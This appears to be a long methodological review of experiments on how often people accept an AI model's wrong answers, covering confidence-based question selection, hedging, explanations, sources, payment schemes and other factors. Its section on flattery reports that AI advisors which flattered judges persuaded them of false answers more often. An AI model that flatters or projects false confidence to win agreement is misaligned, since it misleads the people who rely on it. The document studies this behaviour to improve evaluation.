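### How the choice of questions sets the headline figure

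In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, the final conversation concerned an answer the judge was unsure about, and in the third it concerned the right answer the judge was surest of. The results look very different:

| | Least confident answer | Most confident right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average first confidence | 21–23% | 95% |
| Chance baseline | About 40% | About 3% |
| Model's success in conversation | 84% | 42% |
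| Success above the baseline | About 44 points | About 39 points |

The model's raw success rate was twice as high with unsure judges (84%) as with confident ones (42%). Subtracting the 40% baseline from the 84% makes the two rates about equal. That baseline is untested, so the similarity is weak evidence that confidence makes no difference. The rates also differ in what they cover, since only the 84% includes cases where the model's advice was right.

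Choosing questions by confidence also changes which questions the judges discuss. Some of the 30 questions came up much more often than others, so an average over judges can depend heavily on a few questions. Researchers comparing two models this way need to check that the judges discussed a similar mix of questions with each.

The choice also distorts changes in confidence through regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high ratings to fall when people are asked again. Suppose a judge's true confidence in each of 30 answers is 70, but each rating varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will average about 90, but if the judge rates that answer again without any advice, the second rating will average 70. This drop of about 20 points would look like movement toward the model's answer. In practice, true confidence varies between questions, so the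 drop would usually be smaller.

One result from the third experiment fits this pattern. In the early conversations, which also concerned answers the judges felt sure about, the model sometimes argued for the judge's own answer. Confidence in that answer still fell by an average of 8 points, on the scale that Jones and colleagues halve. Regression to the mean is a likely cause, although some judges had also just learned that the advisor had been wrong before, and those near the top of the scale had little room to rise. When the model disagreed, judges moved 53 points toward its answer. If the same drift occurred there, it would account for about 8 of those 53 points.

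The main problem with right answers given at very low confidence is that many are lucky guesses, which the judge might not repeat.

Researchers can detect both problems with a control group that answers twice without advice, provided they choose its questions by the same rule. They can also ask for confidence twice before the advice, choose questions using the first rating and measure movement from the second, because the luck that raised the first rating will not usually have raised the second. Or they can choose questions using other people's ratings, so that chance variation in a judge's own ratings does not affect which questions that judge gets.

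Some tasks let researchers avoid extreme questions. *General method* describes a judge-advisor task in which people see two boxes very briefly and choose one. Researchers can adjust the difficulty until every participant reaches the same accuracy. Researchers cannot adjust written questions as finely, but they could draw easier or harder ones from a tested bank as each person answers.

### Three things called difficulty

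Researchers may call a question difficult because few people get it right, because the judge feels unsure, or because the judge cannot check the answer. These conditions often occur together, but not always, and each has a different effect on whether judges accept errors.

The share of people who answer correctly without advice shows how many judges start with a right answer that wrong advice could change. It also shows how tempting the wrong answer is. Wrong advice on the canoe question, for instance, mostly repeats what people already believe.

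A judge's confidence predicts how readily they will switch answers, but a judge can be confident about a question that most people get wrong. For example, someone may feel certain that the water level in a pool rises when a rock is thrown into it from a floating boat. The question is hard as measured by the share of right answers, but it seems easy to that person.

How easily a judge can catch a model's error depends on whether the judge can check the answer. Few people know immediately what 17 times 24 is, but most can confirm with pencil and paper that it is 408. They may be just as unsure at first whether a court would admit a piece of evidence, and an hour of reading may not settle it. Errors on the legal question should be much harder to catch, even if people are equally accurate and confident on both questions before they see the model's answers.

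Experiments that vary "difficulty" often change three things at once. In the study by Bogert and colleagues, people shown larger crowds were less accurate, less confident and no longer able to check an estimate by counting quickly. In the first experiment, adding controls that included confidence reduced the extra weight people gave to advice on hard pictures from 0.13 to 0.08. Confidence therefore seems to explain some but not all of the effect of difficulty.

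Researchers can easily measure accuracy and confidence from the judges' first answers. To measure how easy a question is to check, they could give a separate group the same time and tools as the judges, but no AI answer, and see how much the group's accuracy improves.

### When people try to check and still accept the error

*Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, studies people who evaluate answers from a model that knows more than they do. It first reanalyzes a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than people alone or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that these people succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

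The transcripts suggest a simpler explanation for one of the two tasks, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they were most accurate when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues propose that people often relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. The message counts are consistent with this strategy but do not prove it, because people may have asked more about harder questions. On the other task, which used stories too long for people to read in full in the time they had, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

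A judge who copies the model whenever they don't know the answer can score well without any skill at spotting errors. Suppose a judge knows 40 of 100 answers, and a model is right 70% of the time both on those questions and on the rest. The judge answers the 40 correctly and gets 42 of the other 60 right by copying the model. The judge's total of 82 beats the model's 70, but the judge has accepted 18 of the model's 30 errors. On an easier set where the judge knows 90 answers, the same strategy accepts only 3 of 30. The acceptance rate falls from 60% to 10% although neither the model nor the judge has changed. If the model improves until it errs only on questions the judge can't answer, the judge will accept every error it makes.

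Recchia's team then tested what happens when people have little knowledge of their own. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions and then questioned a model that had been right on 75% of them. The extended version of *Confirmation bias* gives their accuracy as about 56% before the conversation and 71% after it. They would have done better by always accepting the model's original answers.

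The main experiment gave people much more opportunity to check the AI's answers. It involved 106 freelancers and 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave a probability, read an answer from GPT-4 and gave a second probability. They then searched online for about 20 minutes, without using chatbots, and gave a final probability. They knew that the AI's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75% were right. Half of the participants also received research suggestions written by GPT-4.

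Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it and again after searching, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they did notice some difference. But after sixteen hours of searching per person, their final accuracy was 74% without the research suggestions and 73% with them, no better than if they had accepted every answer.

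Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support. Finding no contradiction can justify more confidence. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction 40% of the time when the model is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right. A judge who starts at 75% confidence should rise to about 83% after finding nothing and drop to about 27% after finding a contradiction. Averaged over all the wrong answers, confidence should therefore fall from 75% to about 60%. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that people gave too much weight to information that fitted the AI's answer or too little to information that did not. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor information that supports an existing belief.

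No comparison group spent the 20 minutes without searching, so some of the rise may have come from extra time with the question. The result for errors is also based on only 12 wrong answers, all in specialized subjects that most participants did not know. Experts might have caught many of them. Still, clearly not everyone can check an answer just because they have internet access. The experts who reviewed the research suggestions for those 12 questions thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a nonexpert toward the right answer.

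### Reporting a curve instead of an average

In the main experiment, the probability that people gave to the right answer varied about three times as much between questions as between people. With differences that large, an average over one set of questions is a poor guide to another. Two invented models show what it can hide:

| | Wrong answers accepted by unsure judges | Wrong answers accepted by confident judges | Average with equal numbers of each |
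|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Model B | 60% | 50% | 55% |

The averages are equal, but unsure users accept more of model A's errors and confident users accept more of model B's. If 80% of users are unsure, users overall accept 76% of model A's errors and 58% of model B's. If 80% are confident, users overall accept 34% of model A's and 52% of model B's.

To draw a curve, researchers need judges at every level of confidence. They can group first answers into confidence bands, such as 0–20% and 20–40%, and sample questions at random within each band. They then plot how often judges in each band abandon a right answer for the model's wrong one. A second line should show how often judges switch from a wrong answer to the model's right one. The gap between the two lines is the truth advantage at that level of confidence. A third line, from a control group without advice, shows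 how many right answers people would have abandoned anyway.

A fitted curve uses the data more efficiently than separate bands. The usual choice is logistic regression, as in the pooled analysis by Jones and colleagues:

probability of switching = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence))

The parameter a sets the overall level of switching, and b sets how steeply switching changes with confidence. Researchers should estimate both separately for right and wrong advice, and allow for advice being more persuasive on some questions than on others. They should also show the raw switching rate in each confidence band, because the formula assumes a smooth rise or fall and would miss a sudden drop among people who are certain. With 100 disagreements in a band, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small bumps in the raw rates could easily be due to chance.

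Confidence is only one of the three kinds of difficulty, so one curve is not enough. Researchers can draw separate curves for questions that people can and cannot check, and report the share of people who answer each question correctly without help. If a model's errors are persuasive only on questions people cannot check, warning people to verify the answer will probably help little.

For readers who still need a single number, researchers can weight each part of the curve by how often real users have that level of confidence, ideally on the questions the model gets wrong. Jones and colleagues point out that people probably consult AI mostly when they are unsure, so a test built from questions that judges can answer confidently would give too low a figure.

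## Stated confidence, explanations and conversation

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, it rarely gives only the answer. It may state the answer flatly or hedge it, add reasons or links, and reply to objections. Each of these can change how many judges accept the answer, so a test that shows judges only the answer may give a very different result from one that shows them the whole conversation.

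### Why judges use confidence as a cue

The advisor's confidence is one of the few clues to an answer's quality for a judge who cannot check it. Yaniv and Kleinberger's advisors gave both a best guess and a range of years. Jones and colleagues note that judges could have taken a range as wide as 1100 to 2020 as a sign that the advisor had little idea of the answer.

Relying on this cue is reasonable if the advisor is confident more often when right than when wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and sounds sure about 72 of the 80 right answers but only 6 of the 20 wrong ones. Then 92% of its 78 confident answers are right, compared with only 36% of its 22 hesitant ones. A judge with no other information should accept the confident answers and be suspicious of the hesitant ones. But if the model sounds sure about everything, its tone doesn't help the judge tell right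 answers from wrong ones, and each answer has an 80% chance of being right.

Even when the cue is useful, a sensible judge will accept the 6 confident errors. Good confidence signals reduce the number of errors people accept, but the ones they still accept are those that sound most certain.

Researchers call a model calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. To choose which answers to accept, a judge also needs the model to have discrimination, meaning that its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help the judge tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

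Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate how likely a language model's answers to 40 exam questions were to be correct (UC Irvine, 2025). People consistently overestimated the accuracy of the model's default answers. Steyvers calls this difference between perceived and actual reliability the calibration gap. When the team added phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure" to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates followed the phrases closely. Longer explanations also raised people's confidence in the answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Because participants were rating a model's answers, these results do not show how often they would have given up their own.

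### When stated confidence is misleading

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how misleading AI confidence affects people who have already given their own answer. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five options. After answering each puzzle, participants saw advice from a simulated AI system, labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on 10 of the puzzles. They called the confidence calibrated when right advice was labeled high or wrong advice was labeled low, and miscalibrated when the labels were reversed.

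Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with calibrated confidence and by only 2 points on those with miscalibrated confidence. Most of this difference probably came from people ignoring right advice, as the odds that Fregosi and colleagues report suggest:

| Stated confidence | Right first answers lost for every 100 kept, after wrong advice | Wrong first answers kept for every 100 corrected, after right advice |
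|---|---|---|
| High | 46 | 53 |
| Medium | 7 | 144 |
| Low | 14 | 596 |

In a pilot, people working alone solved about 26% of the puzzles. At that rate, about three quarters of first answers are wrong and can benefit from right advice, while a quarter are right and can suffer from wrong advice. If half the advice in each group was right, these odds imply a difference of about 21 points between the calibrated and miscalibrated puzzles, close to the 18 points observed. About 19 of the 21 points come from people rejecting right advice given with low confidence, and about 2 come from confident errors.

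The first column of the table is therefore more useful for measuring errors than the headline result. The odds that people gave up a right answer were about three times as high when wrong advice came with high confidence rather than low. However, everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so the confident errors may have been more tempting answers. People also resisted medium-confidence errors better than low-confidence ones, which supports this suspicion because it should not happen if only the label matters.

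Fregosi and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, which found that overstating an AI system's confidence can sometimes improve people's decisions. This is plausible for an accurate system, because people tend to give good advice too little weight. Overstated confidence would presumably also make the system's errors more persuasive, and an overall accuracy score could hide this.

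### Hedging in ordinary language

Chatbots usually express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues' *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), an early test of such wording, had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw replies presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine, though the researchers had adapted these replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. Half of the answers were wrong, and these were natural errors. One group saw no hedges. Two other groups saw hedges on a random half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but...").

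First-person hedges reduced overall agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8%. Impersonal hedges reduced it to 77.6%, a drop that was not statistically significant. These figures combine right and wrong answers, but an exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues separates them:

| What participants saw | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | Gave the AI's answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|
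| No AI | 35.3% | 77.9% |
| AI that never hedged | 67.0% | 88.5% |
| First-person group, answer without hedge | 56.4% | 92.2% |
| First-person group, answer with hedge | 48.0% | 89.2% |
| Impersonal group, answer without hedge | 67.2% | 94.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer with hedge | 52.0% | 83.1% |

The participants gave no first answers, but the group without AI provides a baseline. About 35% of its members chose the AI's wrong answer without seeing it. When the AI never hedged, its errors raised that share by about 32 percentage points. The first-person hedge limited the increase to about 13 points, so people with the AI were still less accurate than those without it. Part of the harm came from people doing less of their own research. About 93% of the group without AI reported searching the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw the AI without hedges.

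The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong. Even so, the hedges reduced agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones, possibly by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, reported internet searches rose from 23% on unhedged answers to 34% on hedged ones.

People in the first-person group also accepted fewer unhedged errors than people whose AI never hedged (56.4% against 67.0%). This could be chance, but seeing some hedged answers may have made people warier of the unhedged ones too. If so, comparing hedged and unhedged answers within one group understates the effect of hedging, and measuring the full effect requires a group that sees no hedges.

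### Confident words in persuasive chats

Liu and colleagues looked for signs that confident wording helped Claude persuade quiz takers more often than people did. They counted hedges such as "maybe", boosters such as "deeply" and maximizers such as "completely" and "totally". They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through some intermediate variable. The calculation multiplies two estimates:

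effect through maximizers = (Claude's extra use of maximizers) × (rise in compliance per unit of use)

Claude used more maximizers than the human persuaders did, by 0.15 on the researchers' scale. Each unit on that scale was associated with 10.4 percentage points more compliance, so the difference corresponds to about 1.5 points. Claude's total advantage in compliance was 7.6 points, so maximizers might explain about a fifth of it. Claude also used fewer hedges and boosters than the human persuaders, but neither kind of word predicted compliance.

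This is weak evidence that confident words persuade. Nobody assigned the wording at random, so maximizers may accompany other persuasive features of Claude's writing. The analysis also counts words regardless of context, so "completely certain" and "not completely certain" would score the same. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but persuaded fewer people. The analysis suggests that the wording and length of DeepSeek's messages raised compliance by about 3 points, while other features lowered it by nearly 5. The compliance scores also combine true and false claims, so they cannot show whether confident wording makes errors in particular more persuasive.

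### Explanations and sources

If people discount advice because they cannot see the advisor's reasons, as Yaniv and Kleinberger proposed, explanations should make them accept more of a model's answers, including the wrong ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found this pattern. They gave 308 people difficult two-option questions with replies from a fictional model named Theta. The researchers planted the errors by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong one was, then using its responses to write the replies. The replies came with or without an explanation, and with or without three source links.

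| Reply | Agreed when the answer was wrong | Agreed when the answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% |

When answers had no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. The increase may be somewhat larger for right answers, which would fit Zhang's experiment, where seeing the chatbot's reasoning seemed to help students a little to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

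When answers appeared alone, participants agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. Participants did not answer before seeing the AI's answer, and there was no group without AI, so the 78.2% cannot be used to work out how many people the wrong answers persuaded. The differences between the rows are more informative because they show how each addition changed agreement.

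When answers came without an explanation, sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but opened none. More careful people may have been more likely to open the links, so the sources may not explain the whole gap.

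The links led to real pages with mostly accurate information, which often contradicted the wrong answers. A chatbot that cites invented or misleading sources might have the opposite effect, especially on people who do not open the links. Some participants said the mere presence of links made Theta's answers more credible. Evaluators should therefore show judges the links the model provided with its error, not good ones chosen afterwards.

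Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave the two populations as about 430 million and 213 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with the wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. However, only three questions had contradictory explanations, and Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random. If contradictions do help people catch errors, a model that learns to write more consistent explanations could become more persuasive when it is wrong.

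Explanations do not always make advice more influential. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five people. Some first read advice from ChatGPT for or against pushing. When the advice came with an argument, 70% of those advised to push thought it right, compared with 27% of those advised against it. Without the argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. Including an argument made no detectable difference to the advice's large effect.

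Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful dilemma will take any advice that offers a way out. If so, the result may not apply to factual questions, where an explanation can give people evidence. The dilemma also has no agreed right answer, so the experiment measures influence but not whether people accept errors.

### Warnings, highlighting and withheld answers

If the text around an answer affects how many people accept it, changing that text might protect them from wrong answers. Bo and colleagues tested three such changes, and their results show how difficult this is. On the law school questions, only the reminder to verify the information clearly helped people tell good advice from bad. Participants answered 36% of those questions correctly at first and 46% after seeing the advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer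 and the model's.

The same 400 people also estimated the number of beans in a jar, which let the researchers measure how far they moved toward the advice. In this task, the changes clearly discouraged people from using some good advice. One version gave the steps of a calculation but left people to work out the final number, which made them less likely to move toward wrong advice but also toward advice that would have improved their estimate. Another version highlighted uncertain words, which made people less likely to move almost all the way to helpful advice.

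The highlighting may have failed partly because it marked the wrong kind of uncertainty. Bo and colleagues highlighted words the model had given a low probability, with the strongest color for those below about 37%. But a word can have a low probability because there were several ways to phrase a true statement, and a false statement can consist entirely of high-probability words. Participants did not know how the researchers had chosen the words, so they could not take this into account.

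The reminder's benefit on the law school questions may also fade as people see it repeatedly. Each participant saw it only a few times, while a regular chatbot user sees the same notice every day. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it. A test of a warning label should therefore run long enough for the label to become familiar.

### Conversation against a bare hint

In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some judges saw only a one-line message instead of chatting with GPT-4.5. The message named an answer as correct without giving reasons, and the researchers described it as a hint from an experimental AI assistant. In the final round, when wrong advice contradicted the correct answer each judge was most confident in, the hint persuaded 17% of judges, while a conversation persuaded 42%.

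The 17% switch rate for the hint is surprisingly high, since these judges were nearly certain of their answers and the message gave them no reason to change their minds. A good part of the model's influence may therefore have come simply from an AI system naming the answer, although some judges might have switched without any advice.

The additional 25 points could have several causes. The conversation supplied arguments, gave judges more time to think and let the model respond to their doubts. The model could also praise the judges or invent evidence. The comparison does not separate these causes. Adding a third group that received a written explanation without a conversation would let researchers estimate how much comes from the explanation and how much from the exchange. Conversation length does not seem to matter much, since longer chats were not more persuasive in this experiment.

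Conversation may help true answers even more than false ones. In the earlier rounds, among judges who never learned whether the advice was right, Jones and colleagues found the following success rates when the model disagreed with the judge:

| Advice | Success when false | Success when true |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | 32% | 25% |
| Conversation | 48% | 81% |

Talking to the model made both true and false answers more persuasive, but true answers gained far more. Perhaps judges could recognize a good explanation of a true answer, while a bare hint gave them nothing to evaluate. The evidence for this is mixed, though. Each judge in these rounds had an advisor that was always right or always wrong, so the judge's impression of the advisor could also have affected the result. In the first conversations, before judges could form such an impression, true answers succeeded only slightly more often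 than false ones (65% against 59%), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

If the pattern is real, testing only bare answers will understate how persuasive a model's errors are, and understate even more how persuasive its right answers are. Models could also rank differently in conversation than on bare answers, because some may generate much more convincing defenses of their errors than others.

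### Flattery

Jones and colleagues also searched their transcripts for tactics associated with successful persuasion. They used GPT-5.5 to label features of each conversation, after checking that it agreed with human coders about as well as they agreed with each other. When the advising model disagreed with a judge, flattery was associated with 1.55 times the odds of persuading them. For a model that persuades 70% of judges without flattery, odds 1.55 times as high would mean persuading about 78%.

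A model may flatter judges because they have begun to agree with it, which would produce the same association even if flattery had no effect. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at the model's opening message and adjusted for how the judge had begun the conversation. Flattery in that message was associated with 2.49 times the odds of success, which would raise a 70% success rate to about 85%. This makes flattery a more plausible cause, but the judge's first message may still have contained signs of agreement that the labels missed.

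Such associations can easily mislead. For example, phrases that acknowledged the judge's view, such as "I get why you'd think that, but", were associated with failure. The model used them more often when the judge disagreed, so they may have been a sign of resistance rather than a cause of it. The association was no longer significant in the analysis of opening messages.

A model can also persuade people with little flattery. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered judges in 8% of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 40%, yet GPT-5 persuaded most of the confident judges who disagreed with it, even when its answer was false. To learn whether flattery makes a model more persuasive, researchers could instruct the same model to praise randomly chosen judges and not others while defending the same wrong answer. They would need to check that the instruction did not also change its arguments.

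### Whether to hold confidence fixed

An evaluator has to decide whether models should state their errors with equal confidence. Equal confidence isolates the persuasive effect of the answer and its supporting argument. If confidence is left to vary as it does in normal use, the results also reflect how much each model tends to hedge or sound certain.

The two approaches can rank models differently. Suppose judges abandon a right answer in response to 60% of confidently stated errors and 40% of hedged ones, whichever model makes them. Model A hedges half of its errors and model B hedges a tenth. With the models' natural wording, judges accept 50% of model A's errors and 58% of model B's. If the researchers remove all the hedges, the rate is 60% for both. The first approach correctly shows that people are safer with model A. The second shows that model A's advantage comes entirely from hedging,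 which a developer could copy in model B or accidentally remove from model A.

Natural wording is better for estimating harm to users, since a model that admits doubt when it is wrong is less dangerous. But an evaluator who uses it must also test correct answers, in case model A hedges those just as often.

Fixed confidence is better for finding out why one model's errors are more persuasive than another's. Researchers can save a model's natural errors, make a second copy of each with only the confidence changed, and randomly choose which copy a judge sees. Kim and colleagues came close to this in their medical experiment, where they replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with a hedge and left the rest of the reply alone. But a hedge at the start does not make the rest of the reply less assertive, so a reply that opens with "I'm not sure, but" and then makes firm claims still sounds fairly confident.

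Live conversations are harder to control because researchers cannot edit the model's replies in advance. They can instruct the model to express the same level of confidence throughout, but this may also affect which arguments it uses and whether it concedes. It is therefore safer to let the wording vary, record how confident each message sounds, and treat any link between confidence and persuasion as a correlation.

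## Payment for accuracy, feedback and track record

A judge who gives up a right answer after talking to a chatbot may have been persuaded or may not have cared about being right. Jones and colleagues did not pay their judges for right answers, and they acknowledge that this may have left the judges with little motivation.

An unpaid judge has two reasons to adopt an answer without believing it. An indifferent judge may copy the answer because that takes less effort than thinking. A judge may also want to please the experimenter. Someone who answers a question, reads a chatbot's argument and then sees the same question again can easily guess that the researchers are looking for a change of mind. Psychologists call such clues demand characteristics. They can also lead a judge to stick with the original answer in order to look independent.

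Suppose a fifth of judges are indifferent to accuracy and copy whatever advice they see, while the rest abandon a right answer 30% of the time when a model advises a wrong one. The measured switch rate is 20% + 0.8 × 30%, or 44%. If a second model persuades 50% of the attentive judges, its measured rate is 60%. The indifferent judges raise both rates and shrink the difference between the models from 20 points to 16. A control group that answers twice without advice does not reveal this problem, because its members have nothing to copy.

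Paying judges for accuracy motivates them to be right, but it need not make them more resistant to advice. A judge who wants to be right should take good advice more readily. In *Taking Advice*, experienced judges took about twice as much advice on the judgments that mattered most. If judges cannot tell a model's good answers from its bad ones, payment could make them accept more of both.

### How payment schemes change the answers

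The simplest scheme is a fixed bonus for each right answer. It rewards judges for choosing the answer they think most likely, but gives them no reason to report their confidence honestly. It also gives them no reason to admit that they don't know, since a guess might earn the bonus and a wrong answer carries no penalty.

A penalty for wrong answers changes that, provided judges may decline to answer. A judge who wants to earn as much as possible should answer only if

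chance of being right > penalty ÷ (bonus + penalty)

With a bonus and a penalty of 10 cents each, the confidence threshold is 50%. Raising the penalty to 30 cents raises the threshold to 75%. Judges act on how sure they feel, so a penalty does little to protect someone who is confident in a wrong answer.

To reward honest confidence, researchers can use a scoring rule, a formula that sets the payment from the judge's stated confidence and the right answer. Under the quadratic rule, a judge who states confidence r, between 0 and 1, earns 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if right and 1 − r² dollars if wrong. For a judge who is really 70% sure, the average earnings are:

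| Stated confidence | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 70% | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.79 |
| 90% | $0.99 | $0.19 | $0.75 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.70 |

Honesty earns the most on average here, as it does at any other level of confidence. A simpler rule that paid r dollars if right and 1 − r if wrong would fail, because anyone more than 50% sure would earn the most on average by claiming certainty. The quadratic rule's weakness is that it barely penalizes small exaggerations. The average loss is the square of the misstatement, so overstating confidence by 10 percentage points costs one cent of a possible dollar. People who dislike risk will also shade their answers toward 50%, and many participants will not see from the formula that honesty earns the most unless the researchers tell them.

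Prizes for the best performers create different incentives. Liu and colleagues gave £10 to each of the 50 most accurate of the 708 quiz takers who had a persuader, and to each of the 25 most accurate of the 180 who worked alone. A typical quiz taker therefore had about a 7% chance of a prize with a persuader and a 14% chance without one. If the prizes affected effort, they probably motivated the people working alone more, which would slightly exaggerate the harm from false claims and understate the benefit of true ones. A prize also rewards standing out, so someone who expects most people to follow the persuader may gain by doing the opposite.

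Because judges answer twice, researchers have to decide which answer to pay for. If only the final answer counts and judges know that advice is coming, they have little reason to think about the first one. Careless first answers are easy to abandon, so the model will look more persuasive than it is. If only the first answer counts, nothing discourages judges from agreeing out of politeness in their final answer. Paying for both encourages hedging, since a judge who answers A and then B on a two-option question is certain of one bonus. Experimental economists usually solve this by paying for one answer drawn at random. The chance of a bonus is then the average of the two answers' chances of being right, so judges do best by taking both seriously.

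A bonus shown after each question also gives feedback, because the judge can see from it whether the answer was right. Researchers who want to pay for accuracy without giving feedback have to pay one total at the end.

### Payment and feedback together

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested 1,372 people on seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could use or ignore a GPT-4o chat window on the survey page. Shaw and Nave planted errors through hidden instructions, which made the model give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

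The first of the three main experiments had 359 participants, of whom 121 worked without AI and got 45.8% of the problems right. Participants with the AI chat window got 71.0% right when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Right advice therefore raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by 14 (the paper's abstract gives 15). Participants with the AI were also more confident, averaging 77% compared with 65% for those without it, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

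Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny. They found that people who opened the chat followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. But participants didn't give an answer of their own first, so this figure includes people who would have made the same tempting mistake alone.

The fall in accuracy is a better guide, but it averages in the 47% of wrong-advice problems on which people never opened the chat and so didn't see the wrong answer. The whole 14-point fall must come from the other 53%, where it amounts to about 27 points. If people would have solved 46% of those problems alone, wrong advice made them miss about six in ten of the problems they would otherwise have solved. The share may have been higher, because people who enjoyed effortful thinking less used the chat more, and they may have been weaker at the problems to begin with.

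In the second experiment, a 30-second limit on each problem lowered accuracy with and without AI, but did not detectably change how selectively people followed right advice over wrong advice. The third experiment tested payment and feedback together as a remedy. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every problem whether they had been right. The others got neither. Among people who opened the chat, those given payment and feedback rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, against 20.0% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often, at 92.2% against 87.6%.

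Rejection more than doubled, which suggests that people had become much harder to mislead. The accuracy figures suggest something else:

| | Neither | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy lost to wrong advice | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |
| Share of right answers lost | 28% | 29% |

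People with payment and feedback were far better at the problems even without AI. Wrong advice still made them miss nearly the same share of the problems they would otherwise have got right as people without payment and feedback. Much of the extra rejection may therefore have come from people who had worked out the answer themselves, not from greater suspicion of the chatbot. The evidence for this is limited because each person answered only one problem without AI. The figures in the top row have margins of error of about 6 points, so the true share lost could be noticeably higher or lower. Collecting people's answers before they saw the advice would have settled the question by showing how often each group abandoned a right answer.

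### Payment without feedback

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examines whether people who would have admitted ignorance instead give a wrong answer because an AI model supplied one, a harm that most experiments cannot detect. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could always decline to answer.

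The researchers asked about details that rarely appear in written text, so that a language model would have to guess. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that nearly always got these questions wrong. Participants in the first experiment could query it live, and the later experiments reused replies saved from the first. The errors were therefore the model's own, although the researchers had picked the questions to provoke them. Stronger models got many of the questions right, so the results show how people respond to wrong answers but don't measure how often current chatbots give them.

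In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult it. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. Neither experiment paid participants for accuracy. The other three experiments paid half of their participants for accuracy. Those participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question.

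| Experiment | AI advice | Declined, unpaid | Declined, paid | Right, unpaid | Right, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | None | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Study 2 | On request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3 | None | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| Study 3 | On request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4 | None | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| Study 4 | Automatic | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline more often and that AI would weaken this effect. Instead, payment made a small difference or none, with or without AI, and the gap between the two groups stayed about as large as before.

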